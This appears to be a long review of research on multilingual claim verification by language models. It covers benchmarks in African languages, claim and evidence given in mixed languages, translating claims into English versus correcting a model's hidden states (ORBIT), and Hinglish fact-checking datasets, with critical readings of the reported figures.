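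The other half of the dataset covers culture and news. Working in their own language, annotators wrote roughly 810 claims per language from Wikipedia articles and news reports on subjects such as local food, religion and political leaders. These claims sound more like what people in each country might discuss, but they differ between languages, so this half is not a parallel test and has many of the problems of a collection of real fact-checks.

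In every run, the verifier received the full document that the claim was about. Half of the runs also repeated the relevant evidence sentences in the prompt. Azime and colleagues call the other half "without evidence", which is misleading because the document still contained those sentences. They found that repeating the evidence made little consistent difference and suggest that models often rely on their existing knowledge. The result is equally consistent with models having already found the right sentences in the document and therefore gaining little from the repetition.

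### Models that fail in every language

Most of the open models did no better than guessing when the prompt had no worked examples. Without the repeated evidence, seven of the ten averaged 35% or less on the health claims in the African languages. The best, Gemma-3-27B, averaged 60.7%, and Llama 3 70B averaged 51.1%.

A low score in one language doesn't prove that a model can't read that language. On a health test with 698 claims per language, AfriqueQwen-14B, which its developers trained further on African languages, got 232 claims right (33.2%) in Twi. It got the same number right in English, Amharic, Oromo, Shona and Wolof, so a language gap doesn't explain its failure. In the five African languages, its score also stayed the same across three different prompts. The model almost certainly chose the same label for every claim.

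The researchers took whichever of the three possible labels AfriqueQwen gave the highest probability, rather than having it write one, so its answers can't have been in the wrong format. The model was apparently biased toward one label regardless of what the document or claim contained.

The same habit produces a false gap between languages on the culture and news claims, where the mix of labels differs by language. With the repeated evidence, AfriqueQwen and another model, Tiny-Aya-Global, both scored 38.6% in Wolof and 30.6% in Twi, and again the scores did not vary across prompts.

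The language gap can depend on the prompt, even for a model that does the task. Without the repeated evidence, Gemma-3-27B scored 79.5% on the English health claims and 71.7% on the Amharic ones. Repeating the evidence, with the same claims and documents, raised its English score to 84.4% and lowered its Amharic score to 40.2%, so the gap grew from 7.8 to 44.2 points. The Amharic evidence sentences are probably not at fault, because GPT-5.2 lost only about one point more in Amharic than in English from the same change.

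Results also varied with the wording of the instructions. With repeated evidence, Gemma averaged 72.9% in Swahili, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points across three prompts. A study that used only one of those prompts could have reported a much larger or smaller gap.

### What three examples and fine-tuning changed

Azime and colleagues next put three worked examples in the prompt, one for each label. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned AfriqueQwen on the dataset's training set, which has 2,328 claims across all languages and both subject areas. Of the methods they tried, 8-bit QLoRA worked best. It stores the original model's weights at reduced numerical precision, keeps them fixed, and trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy on the health claims with the repeated evidence.

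| Language | GPT-5.2, no examples | AfriqueQwen, no examples | AfriqueQwen, three examples | AfriqueQwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.2 | 33.2 | 92.3 | 65.2 |
| Amharic | 80.9 | 33.2 | 71.1 | 63.7 |
| Hausa | 78.2 | 34.5 | 84.2 | 64.2 |
| Igbo | 79.5 | 33.3 | 83.4 | 61.5 |
| Oromo | 78.7 | 33.2 | 86.4 | 62.9 |
| Shona | 80.8 | 33.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 |
| Swahili | 82.5 | 35.0 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
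| Twi | 75.6 | 33.2 | 58.2 | 45.2 |
| Wolof | 73.9 | 33.2 | 55.0 | 46.9 |
| Yoruba | 78.5 | 33.9 | 79.3 | 62.4 |
| Zulu | 77.4 | 34.5 | 81.8 | 63.8 |
| African average | 78.6 | 33.7 | 77.3 | 60.0 |

Three examples raised AfriqueQwen's average across the African languages from 34% to 77%. Three examples are too few to teach a model Hausa, so it must already have been able to read the claims and needed only to be shown the task. With the examples, its average came within about a point of GPT-5.2's, and it scored higher than GPT-5.2 in English and seven of the African languages.

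The examples also revealed a language gap. AfriqueQwen had scored about the same in every language without them, but with them it scored an average of 15 points lower in African languages than in English. The gap was only 5.4 points in Shona but 34.1 in Twi and 37.3 in Wolof. Accuracy still rose by more than 20 points in every African language, so the gap does not mean that the examples made the model worse in those languages.

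Fine-tuning instead narrowed the gap with English. Eight of the African languages were within four points of English, and Swahili was slightly ahead, though Twi and Wolof remained 20.0 and 18.3 points behind. But fine-tuning was less accurate than using three examples in every language. English dropped the most, by 27 points, which accounts for much of the narrowing. A fact-checker working in Hausa would be better served by the three-example version, which was right on 84% of claims, compared with 64% for the fine-tuned version.

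This result shows that a smaller language gap is not always an improvement. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is inherently worse, because the training set was small and the researchers did not search for the best settings. The choice of method also had a large effect. With 4-bit QLoRA, the African average reached only 45%, and training all of the model's parameters left it at 33%, no better than before.

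The low scores in Twi and Wolof probably reflect a shortage of text. The researchers report that MADLAD, a large multilingual collection, has 5 MB of text in Wolof and 25 MB in Twi, compared with 2,400 MB in Swahili. But the amount of text doesn't explain the whole ranking. Oromo has 88 MB and Amharic has 509 MB, yet AfriqueQwen, when given three examples, scored 15 points higher in Oromo than in Amharic.

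GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, performed much more consistently across languages. Its accuracy averaged 4.6 points lower in the African languages than in English, with the largest gap, 9.3 points, in Wolof. It did better without the repeated evidence, scoring 88.3% in English, 87.0% in Amharic, 79.2% in Twi and 77.4% in Wolof. Giving it three examples did not help. A capable model can therefore nearly close the gap in some languages with little text, at least when it receives the right document. In practice it would first have to find that document, and search models were much worse at this in the African languages than in English.

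### Swahili is both the best and the worst language

On the culture and news claims, GPT-5.2 with the repeated evidence scored 97.5% in English and averaged 81.9% in the African languages. This 15.6-point gap is more than three times the gap on the health claims.

Among the African languages, GPT-5.2 scored highest in Swahili on health claims (82.5%) but lowest in Swahili on culture and news claims (71.2%). It clearly reads Swahili well, so the Swahili culture and news claims were probably harder, or had more debatable labels, than those in other languages. The English culture and news claims may have been unusually easy, since Gemma-3-27B scored 98.7% on them, compared with 84.4% on the English health claims.

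The parallel half is therefore the better guide to how language affects GPT-5.2. The native half is closer to the claims that people in each country would want checked, and the low Swahili score suggests that the model might perform poorly on such claims in Swahili. But without English translations of the Swahili claims, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the language. Translating each language's native claims into English, as *INCLUDE-2.0* did with exam questions, would make it possible to measure this.

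### The claim in one language and the evidence in another

A verifier often has to check a claim in a small language against evidence in English, or the reverse. Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) tested these combinations systematically in *ORBIT*, using a dataset called MOCHEG-XL. They also used it to evaluate ORBIT, their method of correcting a model's internal representations. They made the dataset from MOCHEG, an English dataset in which each claim comes with written evidence and images, by translating the text into eight languages with Google's translation service. Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese and Japanese have plenty of text available, while Javanese, Welsh, Māori and Tigrinya have much less.

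Each claim can appear in any of nine languages, and so can its evidence, which gives 81 combinations. The images are the same in all of them. The main test covers 2,442 claims, with almost equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable ones, so always answering "refuted" would score 33.8%.

The main model was Qwen3-VL 4B, which can read text and images and is small enough for a fact-checking organisation to run on its own hardware. With everything in English, it scored 55.0%. The table shows how the score changed when the researchers changed the language of the evidence, the claim or both. The last column is calculated by subtracting the two separate losses from 55.0%, which gives the combined score if the losses simply added up.

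| Language | Only the evidence | Only the claim | Both | Both, if losses added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 47.7% | 48.3% | 45.2% | 41.0% |
| Welsh | 43.2% | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.6% |
| Māori | 38.7% | 42.8% | 35.4% | 26.5% |
| Tigrinya | 37.0% | 40.1% | 35.0% | 22.1% |

Trieu and colleagues conclude that the language of the evidence is the dominant cause of the collapse, and that the language of the claim hardly matters once the evidence is in a low-resource language. The first conclusion is only partly right. Tigrinya evidence lowered the model's score by 18.0 points, but a Tigrinya claim alone lowered it by 14.9. In Javanese the losses were 7.3 and 6.7 points. Across the four languages, the loss from the claim was between 73% and 92% of the loss from the evidence, even though a claim is much shorter than the passage that goes with it.

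The result is similar across the whole grid. Switching the evidence from English to Tigrinya lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, averaged over all nine claim languages. Making the same switch in the claim lowered it by 11.5 points, averaged over all nine evidence languages.

The claim's language seems to matter little in the last two rows of the table, partly because accuracy had little room to fall. With Tigrinya evidence, the model scored only 3.2 points above the 33.8% it would get by always answering "refuted". Making the claim Tigrinya as well lowered accuracy by another 2.0 points. If the separate losses from a Tigrinya claim and Tigrinya evidence had added up, accuracy would have dropped to 22.1%, far below chance. The small extra loss is therefore not evidence that the model could handle a Tigrinya claim.

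The Javanese result of 45.2% is well above chance, so guessing can't explain it. Having the claim and evidence in the same language seems to have helped there. Javanese claims with Javanese evidence scored 4.1 points more than the two separate losses would predict, and the Welsh pair scored 7.9 points more. The benefit disappeared when the claim was in one of these languages and the evidence was in the other. Javanese claims with Welsh evidence scored 37.1%, close to the predicted 36.6%, and Welsh claims with Javanese evidence scored 37.2%, below the predicted 39.1%.

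Trieu and colleagues write that the advantage of matching languages "vanishes entirely" in the low-resource languages, but it seems to persist in these cells. One plausible reason is that a model can match words that appear in both the claim and the evidence without understanding either. If so, some of its correct verdicts in Welsh may depend on these shared words, which a paraphrase could remove.

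The statement about evidence fits their other two models better. Gemma 4 E2B lost 12.7 points when the evidence was in Tigrinya and 4.8 when the claim was. For LFM2-VL 3B, the losses were 16.1 and 9.5. LFM2-VL also fell to 34.6%, close to chance, on English claims with Vietnamese evidence, even though the researchers count Vietnamese as a high-resource language. Whether a model has enough text in a language depends on what its developers used for training.

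Translation errors may explain some of the loss, and they probably affect the evidence more than the claims. GPT-5.4 Mini rated how well the translations kept the original meaning. The Māori claims averaged 87.6 out of 100 and the Māori evidence 76.6, while the Japanese scores were nearly equal, at 91.6 and 90.3. The researchers argue that the core facts survived translation. The score of 76.6 makes that doubtful for Māori, and GPT-5.4 Mini's own command of Māori is uncertain. Until Māori speakers check the passages, we can't tell how much of the larger loss from Māori evidence is due to translation errors.

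The images probably matter less than the paper suggests. Trieu and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to a failure to connect low-resource text with pictures. But when they tested Qwen3-VL without images on a separate set of claims, it scored 54.3% in English and lost 12.6 points when the evidence was in Welsh, compared with a loss of 11.8 points on the main test, which included images. When the claim was in Māori, it lost 14.8 points without images and 12.2 with them. The model seems to fail mainly because it doesn't understand the text, so the grid is also relevant to text-only verifiers.

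## Translating claims into English, and correcting the model instead

When a verifier does better in English, the simplest remedy is to translate each claim into English before checking it. This needs no labelled claims or further training, and it works even with commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access. But translation can change a claim's meaning, and the measured benefit varies between studies. Another approach leaves the text in its original language and corrects the model's internal activations as it processes the text.

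### Pre-translation and self-translation

In pre-translation, a separate system such as Google Translate translates the claim into English, and the verifier receives only the translation. For self-translation, Singhal and colleagues had the same model translate the claim in one chat session and judge the translation in another, so it couldn't refer to the original wording when it gave its verdict. They compared both methods with direct inference, in which the model judges the claim in its original language.

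Anyone using a verifier that relies on evidence must also decide whether to translate the evidence. It is usually much longer than the claim, so translating it takes more computation and creates more chances for error. Trieu and colleagues translated both with a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, which they limited to 512 tokens at a time. They had to split long passages into chunks of about 80 words, translate each one separately and join the results. If a chunk begins with a pronoun, the model has to translate it without the earlier text that shows whom it refers to.

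### How a translation error can change a verdict

The examples below are invented. In each one, a small error in the translation changes the correct verdict.

| Original claim | Faulty translation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kal sabhi bank band" (Hindi, posted on 14 August) | All banks closed yesterday | Banks close on 15 August | A true claim looks false |
| "1.5 crore gharon ko muft gas connection mila" (Hindi) | 1.5 million homes got a free gas connection | 15 million homes got one | A true claim looks false |
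| "La deuda supera un billón de pesos" (Spanish) | The debt exceeds one billion pesos | The debt is 40 billion pesos | A false claim looks true |

The Hindi word "kal" means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow". The verb's tense normally shows which is meant, but this headline has no verb. A crore is ten million, so 1.5 crore is 15 million. The Spanish "billón" is a million million, or a trillion in English.

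Each error affects only one word, so an automatic score for the quality of the whole sentence may barely drop. The damage also depends on what else was translated. If the system made the same mistake with "crore" in the evidence, both texts would have 1.5 million and the verdict would be right by luck.

Trieu and colleagues had a model translate its own input and told it to keep names, dates, numbers and units unchanged. That instruction would leave "1.5 crore" as it is, which is safe if the verifier can interpret the word. It would not help with "kal", because English has no word that covers both meanings. Giving the verifier the original alongside the translation might catch some of these errors, if the model can process the language at all.

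### GPT-3.5 did much better on English translations

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on fact-checked claims in English and 13 other languages. They took up to 500 claims per language from a public collection, reduced the fact-checkers' ratings to four labels, and translated every non-English claim with Google's translation service. The model then judged both the original and the translation.

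They ran the test twice, once with the model working from memory and once letting it write its own Google queries, with up to three rounds of ten results each. They removed fact-checking sites from the results so that the model couldn't look up the answer. The table gives F1 in %.

| Language | Memory, original | Memory, English | Search, original | Search, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 81.9 | 83.6 | 47.3 | 70.8 |
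| Indonesian | 79.6 | 87.5 | 73.4 | 77.3 |
| French | 72.3 | 75.6 | 56.1 | 79.6 |
| Thai | 66.5 | 50.4 | 66.7 | 55.7 |
| Portuguese | 64.3 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Tamil | 51.6 | 67.7 | 34.9 | 63.0 |
| Spanish | 49.5 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 63.0 |
| Italian | 47.1 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 40.2 |
| Chinese | 42.9 | 68.6 | 55.4 | 71.9 |
| Hebrew | 40.7 | 56.5 | 34.4 | 63.8 |
| Farsi | 36.3 | 72.0 | 48.6 | 69.2 |
| Telugu | 27.2 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
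| Azerbaijani | 15.6 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 43.4 |

When the model worked from memory, translation raised F1 in every language except Thai, which had only 69 claims. With search, it also lowered F1 in Portuguese and Italian. The gains averaged about 14 points from memory and 12 with search, but they varied widely. Telugu gained 40 points from memory and only 7 with search, because searching had already raised the score on the untranslated claims from 27 to 70. In Turkish, the score on the untranslated claims fell sharply when the model could search, and translation recovered much of the loss.

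The accuracy figures are less favourable to translation. With search, translating the claim lowered accuracy in five of the 13 languages. In Hebrew it fell from 85.7% to 73.6%, although F1 nearly doubled. The accuracies can't cover every claim, since the 50.00% reported for 69 Thai claims would mean 34.5 correct answers. The prompt Quelle and Bovet print allows the answer "uncertain", so they probably left those answers out. If so, the scores for originals and translations may cover different claims.

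The gains may come partly from the model recalling rumours it has already seen, as well as from better reading. Rumours spread between languages, so the English version of a Farsi claim may resemble an English fact-check in the model's training data. If so, translation would do little for a new rumour that has circulated only in Farsi.

### Newer models often did worse on translations

Singhal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result a year later with newer models. They took 600 claims for each of five language families from X-Fact and prompted six models to give each claim one of five labels, from "true" to "false", without supplying evidence. Picking a label at random would give 20% accuracy. They report accuracy only by family, though one family contains only Georgian. The averages below are calculated from their results for the six models.

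| Languages | Average, original | Average, self-translation | Average, pre-translation | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, self-translation | GPT-4o, pre-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish | 28.5% | 21.4% | 19.6% | 30.8% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Polish, Russian, Serbian | 30.4% | 21.2% | 19.9% | 33.2% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| Azerbaijani, Turkish | 22.5% | 20.8% | 19.7% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
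| Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi | 22.0% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 26.2% |
| Georgian | 5.3% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 4.7% | 21.8% | 21.2% |

Translation lowered accuracy in the first three groups and raised it in the last two. Singhal and colleagues conclude that models should judge claims directly in well-resourced languages, and that translation works better for languages with less text.

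The Georgian result doesn't support the second half of that advice. The Georgian set has 120 claims for each label, so a verifier that always gave the same answer would get 120 right. Llama 3.1 405B got none right. A model that couldn't read Georgian would score near 20%, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the scoring matched Georgian answers to the labels. Translation raised the models' scores only to about the level of guessing, so it doesn't show that they could check the claims.

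The Indian-language results are also doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B has identical counts for the original claims and for English claims, and the 405B model has identical counts with and without pre-translation. Some of these rows may be copying errors.

The losses in the Romance and Slavic languages are harder to dismiss, because the models did clearly better than guessing on the originals. The same six models averaged 29.0% on claims first made in English, so English itself was not the obstacle. Translation also did not reliably produce clearer answers, although the paper suggests it did. In the Romance languages, self-translation nearly tripled the number of inconclusive answers, from 209 to 616 out of 3,600. When the models gave a clear verdict, it was correct 26% of the time after self-translation, compared with 30% on the originals.

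Poor translations don't obviously explain this. Singhal and colleagues scored the translations with COMETKiwi, a model that estimates quality without a human reference, and subtracted the average from one. They call the result "translation bias", but it measures translation quality, and lower is better. The models' own translations scored between 0.16 and 0.21 for every model and language family, including the families where accuracy fell. Google's translations scored 0.33 for Romance languages and 0.11 for Turkic ones. This would mean Google translates Turkish far better than French, which is implausible enough to cast doubt on the scores.

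Another possible cause is that translation removes clues about where a claim comes from. A French post saying that unemployment has fallen to 7% is probably about France, but its English translation could be about almost any country. Quelle and Bovet gave GPT-3.5 the author and date of each claim, which would have restored some of that context.

The age of the models may matter more. GPT-3.5 was much weaker outside English than GPT-4o, so translation could help it more. Similarly, in the exam tests by Romanou and colleagues, translation into English helped most open-weight models but not the commercial ones. Translation mainly adds errors when a model already handles the original language well.

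### Gains in Greek and Romanian

Shah offers more recent evidence, though with two small models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English, and the verifiers judged both versions with undamaged gold evidence. The last column shows roughly how much of the gap with English claims the translation closed. The figure is only rough because the English claims differ from the Greek and Romanian ones.

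| Verifier | Claims | Original | Translated | English claims | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% | 80.0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% | 80.0% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% | 58.4% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% | 58.4% | 36% |

Llama gained 33 to 39 points from translation, while Qwen gained only 4 to 8. Qwen had less to gain because it had done much better on the original Greek and Romanian claims, and it also scored lower than Llama in English. A newsroom therefore could not assume that a gain measured on one model would carry over to another of similar size.

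Shah describes translating the claims but never mentions translating the evidence, which consists of fact-checking articles with the verdict removed. If the articles stayed in Greek and Romanian, translation can't have helped the models understand them. The untranslated evidence could then account for some of the remaining gap, which Shah attributes partly to context lost in translation. The result would also be useful to anyone with a small budget, since translating one sentence costs far less than translating a whole article.

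If GPT-4o-mini translated the articles too, the experiment tested something else, because this stronger model would have done all the reading in Greek and Romanian while the small verifier worked entirely in English.

Under either reading, part of Llama's gain may come from choosing a different label, because Shah's accuracy mostly measures how often a model answers "refuted". Llama might be more likely to give that answer when the claim is in English. Shah also had two stronger models grade the verifiers' explanations, and their grades support this suspicion. Llama's accuracy on Romanian claims nearly tripled, but the average grade DeepSeek R1 gave Llama's logic rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5. The grade for its use of evidence rose more, from 2.3 to 3.1. In Greek, the logic grade rose from 2.9 to 3.2, still below the 3.6 Llama received in English.

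Two changes to the experiment would resolve most of this uncertainty. Translating the claim and the evidence separately would show which translation helps. Adding claims that the evidence supports would show whether the model had become more accurate or only more likely to label claims "refuted".

### Training on text written in the language

Translation can also supply training data, and training on it nearly closed the gap with English in *XFEVER*. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, object that machine translation introduces artefacts and breaks the link to human-written documents. A verifier trained on translated Arabic may learn patterns peculiar to the translations and then be used on quite different Arabic.

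FactNet, their alternative, links facts to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. The facts come from Wikidata, a database in which volunteers record statements such as a person's date of birth. For each statement, a program searches the subject's Wikipedia page in each language for a sentence, table cell or information-box entry that contains the recorded value. The program follows fixed rules and uses no generated or translated text. FactNet links 1.7 billion statements to 3.01 billion pieces of evidence.

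Human reviewers checked a sample of 4,200 links and estimated that 92.1% of all links are correct. The method works less well for the languages with the fewest resources, which need it most. In that group, 88.3% of links were correct, and the program missed an estimated 36% of the evidence, compared with 17% in the best-resourced group. The five largest languages supply 63.4% of the evidence, and the smallest 200 together supply 2.7%.

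A developer building a verifier for a small language may therefore still need translated data. Wikidata statements also differ from the claims fact-checkers see. Matching birth dates with Wikipedia sentences gives a model little training in checking rumours about vaccines or elections, however natural the language of those sentences.

### Correcting the model's hidden states

ORBIT, the method that Trieu and colleagues propose, adjusts a language model's hidden states and leaves the text and the model's parameters unchanged. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the model. A Tigrinya sentence and its English translation should ideally produce similar hidden states, since they mean the same thing. ORBIT measures the average difference between the two and adds part of it to the hidden states whenever the model processes Tigrinya.

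ORBIT measures the difference in a one-off calibration on 372 claims, each with its evidence and image, in both languages, without using verdict labels. For each example, the model processes three versions: everything in English, only the claim in Tigrinya, and only the evidence in Tigrinya. ORBIT averages the hidden states at the eighth layer separately over the claim tokens (μc) and the evidence tokens (μe). In the equations below, the brackets give the language of the claim, then the language of the evidence.

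Claim offset: vc = μc(English, English) − μc(Tigrinya, English)

Evidence offset: ve = μe(English, English) − μe(English, Tigrinya)

ORBIT then reverses any offset that points away from the average of the first 16, so that opposite offsets don't cancel out, and averages the offsets over all the examples. In three test combinations, leaving out the reversal lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 3.0 points. It would have made no difference if all the offsets had pointed in roughly the same direction, so the gap between Tigrinya and English probably varies more across examples than a single correction allows for.

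When the verifier later checks a new claim, ORBIT adds the averaged offsets to the hidden states h at the same layer:

For each token of the claim: new h = h + λc × vc

For each token of the evidence: new h = h + λe × ve

The multipliers λc and λe set the strength of the correction. If only the claim or only the evidence is in a foreign language, the multiplier is λ = 0.05. If both are, ORBIT divides λ between them according to the lengths of the two offsets, written |vc| and |ve|:

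λc = λ × |ve| / (|vc| + |ve|)

λe = λ × |vc| / (|vc| + |ve|)

The formula always makes the two corrections equally long by giving the longer offset the smaller multiplier. For example, if the claim offset has length 30 and the evidence offset has length 10, then λc is 0.0125 and λe is 0.0375, and both corrections have length 0.375.

With λ at 0.05, ORBIT moves a foreign text at most one-twentieth of the measured distance towards English. Trieu and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5, and the lowest worked best, so an even smaller correction might have done better.

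### What ORBIT recovers and what it costs

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL 4B on MOCHEG-XL, the test that combines claims and evidence in nine languages. The figures are averages over all nine claim languages, and the last three columns give the change in accuracy in points.

| Evidence | Accuracy, uncorrected | Loss compared with English evidence | NLLB-200 translation | Self-translation | ORBIT |
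|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 42.4% | 7.5 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| Welsh | 39.7% | 10.3 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Māori | 36.0% | 13.9 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Tigrinya | 34.8% | 15.2 | +2.6 | +0.2 | +1.8 |

ORBIT's average gain over the four languages is 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But ORBIT recovers only about a third of the loss in Javanese and an eighth in Tigrinya. With Tigrinya evidence, the corrected model still averages under 37%, slightly above chance.

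The gains were 1.7 points for Gemma 4 E2B and 3.9 for LFM2-VL 3B, averaged over the same four languages. Trieu and colleagues also tested random corrections of the same length on six language combinations. These raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.0 for ORBIT. They raised LFM2-VL's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 5.8 for ORBIT, so a good part of LFM2-VL's improvement with ORBIT may be unrelated to language.

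ORBIT beat both forms of translation on average for all three models, but the comparison favours it because NLLB-200 is a small translator. Trieu and colleagues left out larger and commercial translators because they were interested in organisations with little computing power. Even so, NLLB-200 beat ORBIT with Tigrinya evidence on all three models. The foreign texts in this test are themselves translations from English, so a perfect translator would restore the original text and the model's English score of 55.0%. For a Tigrinya claim with Tigrinya evidence, that would be a gain of 20 points, compared with ORBIT's 2.1. A better translator could therefore easily beat ORBIT.

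ORBIT's advantage in speed is clearer. Qwen3-VL took 1,057 seconds to check the 2,442 test claims on its own and 1,259 seconds with ORBIT, an increase of 19%. Translating first with NLLB-200 brought the total to 2,007 seconds. Self-translation took 20,888 seconds, almost 20 times as long as the model took on its own, because it had to write out every evidence passage in English before judging the claim.

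The calibration also needs translations, and Trieu and colleagues used Google's. Their test texts came from the same service, so the offsets may partly correct for Google's style of Tigrinya and work less well on text written by Tigrinya speakers. Human translators could provide better examples at a modest cost, since few are needed. With Vietnamese claims and Javanese evidence, accuracy was 48.5% with 32 examples and 48.6% with the full 372.

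Developers could also use the length of the evidence offset to spot languages in which a model is likely to fail, without needing labelled claims. Across the evidence languages, this length correlated with Qwen3-VL's accuracy at −0.986, so a longer offset almost always meant a lower score. The correlation is based on only nine languages, all from the same machine-translated test.

ORBIT also makes Qwen3-VL worse at identifying claims that lack enough evidence, which is its most worrying side effect for a fact-checker. The F1 score for "not enough information" fell with every evidence language, by 8.4 points in English, 5.5 in Javanese and 0.4 in Tigrinya, while the scores for the other two labels rose. Trieu and colleagues suggest that the correction overshoots and pushes borderline claims towards "supported" or "refuted". A newsroom that sends undecided claims for human review would then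 review fewer of them and publish more wrong verdicts. It would also need an open-weight model, because ORBIT can't access a commercial model's hidden states.

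## Claims in mixed languages and in Roman script

Translation and hidden-state correction both depend on knowing what language a claim is in. A translator such as NLLB-200 needs the source language as an input, and ORBIT needs a separate offset for each language. A post written in Latin letters with Hindi grammar and English nouns fits neither method well. Research on such posts covers Hindi and other South Asian languages best.

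### How people write these posts

Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, has 47 base letters plus vowel marks and joined forms. Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* that typing them on a 26-letter keyboard takes special input software and frequent mode switching. To avoid this, many people spell words as they sound in Latin letters. Gharami and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of social media posts mixing Hindi and English, in which 93.17% of native Hindi speakers' posts were in Roman script and 2.93% in Devanagari. They also cite a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share who preferred Hinglish rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020.

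The use of Roman script varies by language. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation. In their sample, 82% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu messages were in Roman script, compared with only 39% of Marathi and 41% of Nepali messages. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari, so keyboards alone can't explain the difference.

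When people mix languages within a sentence, one language, which linguists call the matrix language, usually supplies the grammar, and the other supplies some of the nouns and verbs. In the invented post "Sarkar ne petrol ka price 20 rupees kam kar diya" ("The government has cut the price of petrol by 20 rupees"), the word order and small grammatical words are Hindi, so Hindi is the matrix language. The English words are all nouns.

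### The code-mixing index

Researchers measure how heavily a text mixes languages with the code-mixing index:

Code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − words in the main language / words that belong to any language)

The petrol post has six Hindi words (sarkar, ne, ka, kam, kar, diya) and three English ones (petrol, price, rupees). The number 20 belongs to neither language, so it isn't counted. The index is 100 × (1 − 6/9), or 33. A post entirely in Hindi scores 0, and a post in two languages scores at most 50, when each language supplies half the words.

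The result depends on how someone labels each word. Hindi speakers use "petrol" as an ordinary Hindi word, and counting it as one lowers the index to 22. The index also doesn't measure how often the language changes. A post with six Hindi words followed by three English ones would also score 33, although it switches only once.

Some researchers therefore count the switches too. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, add the number of switches to the number of words outside the main language, then divide by the total number of words. The petrol post switches four times. If the number in the post counts as English, the post scores (4 + 4)/10, or 0.8. Values from the two formulas can't be compared, even after multiplying the second by 100.

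### Claims by Indian chief ministers

Few researchers have tested claim verification directly on mixed text. In *HiFACTMix*, Thakur, Sharma and Chopra (2025) collected 1,500 Hinglish claims by the chief ministers of 28 Indian states from speeches, interviews and social media posts. People gathered and checked the evidence for each claim by hand. The labels are true, false, partially true and unverified. English accounts for 55% of the tokens in the claims, so if the rest are Hindi, the code-mixing index of the whole collection is about 45, close to the maximum.

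The researchers trained their verifier on 70% of the claims and tested it on 20%, or 300 claims. It reached 84.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 82.1%. The best of their four baselines, CM-BERT, a small model trained on Hinglish text, reached 75.2% and 71.3%, which means it got about 27 fewer claims right. The other baselines were two multilingual models and a fact-checking system trained on English.

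It is unclear whether the new verifier uses evidence to reach its verdicts. According to the step-by-step description, a language model called MuRIL converts the claim into a list of 768 numbers, and a small classifier predicts the label from those numbers. The system looks up the most similar piece of evidence only after that, and uses it to write an explanation. A verifier built this way would label the claim without using any evidence. Yet Thakur and colleagues credit the evidence search with 5.8 points of accuracy and blame some errors on unrelated evidence that shared words with the claim. Both statements make sense only if the evidence affects the verdict.

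If the classifier is given only the claim, it may be predicting the verdict from the wording, as mBERT did on X-Fact. The risk is greater when the same politicians appear in the training and test data. The dataset averages 54 claims per chief minister, and the researchers do not report keeping any minister's claims out of training.

The description of the data also has gaps. Thakur and colleagues describe the labels as balanced in one place and unevenly distributed in another, so it isn't clear what a verifier would score by always choosing the most common label. They list "unverified" as the dataset's fourth label but "partially false" as the classifier's. They also don't explain how claims from states such as Tamil Nadu, where politicians seldom speak Hindi, came to be in Hinglish. Some of the claims may be translations.

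The researchers didn't test the same claims in Hindi or English, which is the most important omission for measuring the effect of mixing languages. Without that comparison, the 84.3% can't be used to calculate a gap between mixed and single-language claims. They also didn't test prompted language models such as GPT-4o, which people are more likely to ask about a politician's claim than a purpose-built classifier.

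### News claims in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish

In *Towards Inclusive Fact-Checking* (*Computación y Sistemas*, 2025), Pal, Jana and colleagues included single languages as well as mixed text. They collected news headlines in English, Hindi and Bengali, but took the mixed claims from an existing collection of romanised tweets because no news sites publish in Hinglish. The dataset has 597 English, 410 Hindi, 489 Bengali and 321 mixed pairs of claim and evidence, each labelled "supported" or "refuted". They used half of each set for testing, including 162 mixed pairs.

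For each claim, three language models each wrote a passage of evidence, and an annotator searched for a fourth. Annotators then picked the best of the four. Nearly all the headlines were supported, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite supporting passages until they contradicted the headline. In one printed example, the headline says that India's Supreme Court stayed an order to remove a police chief, and the rewritten passage says that it did not. This true headline is labelled "refuted" because it is paired with false evidence.

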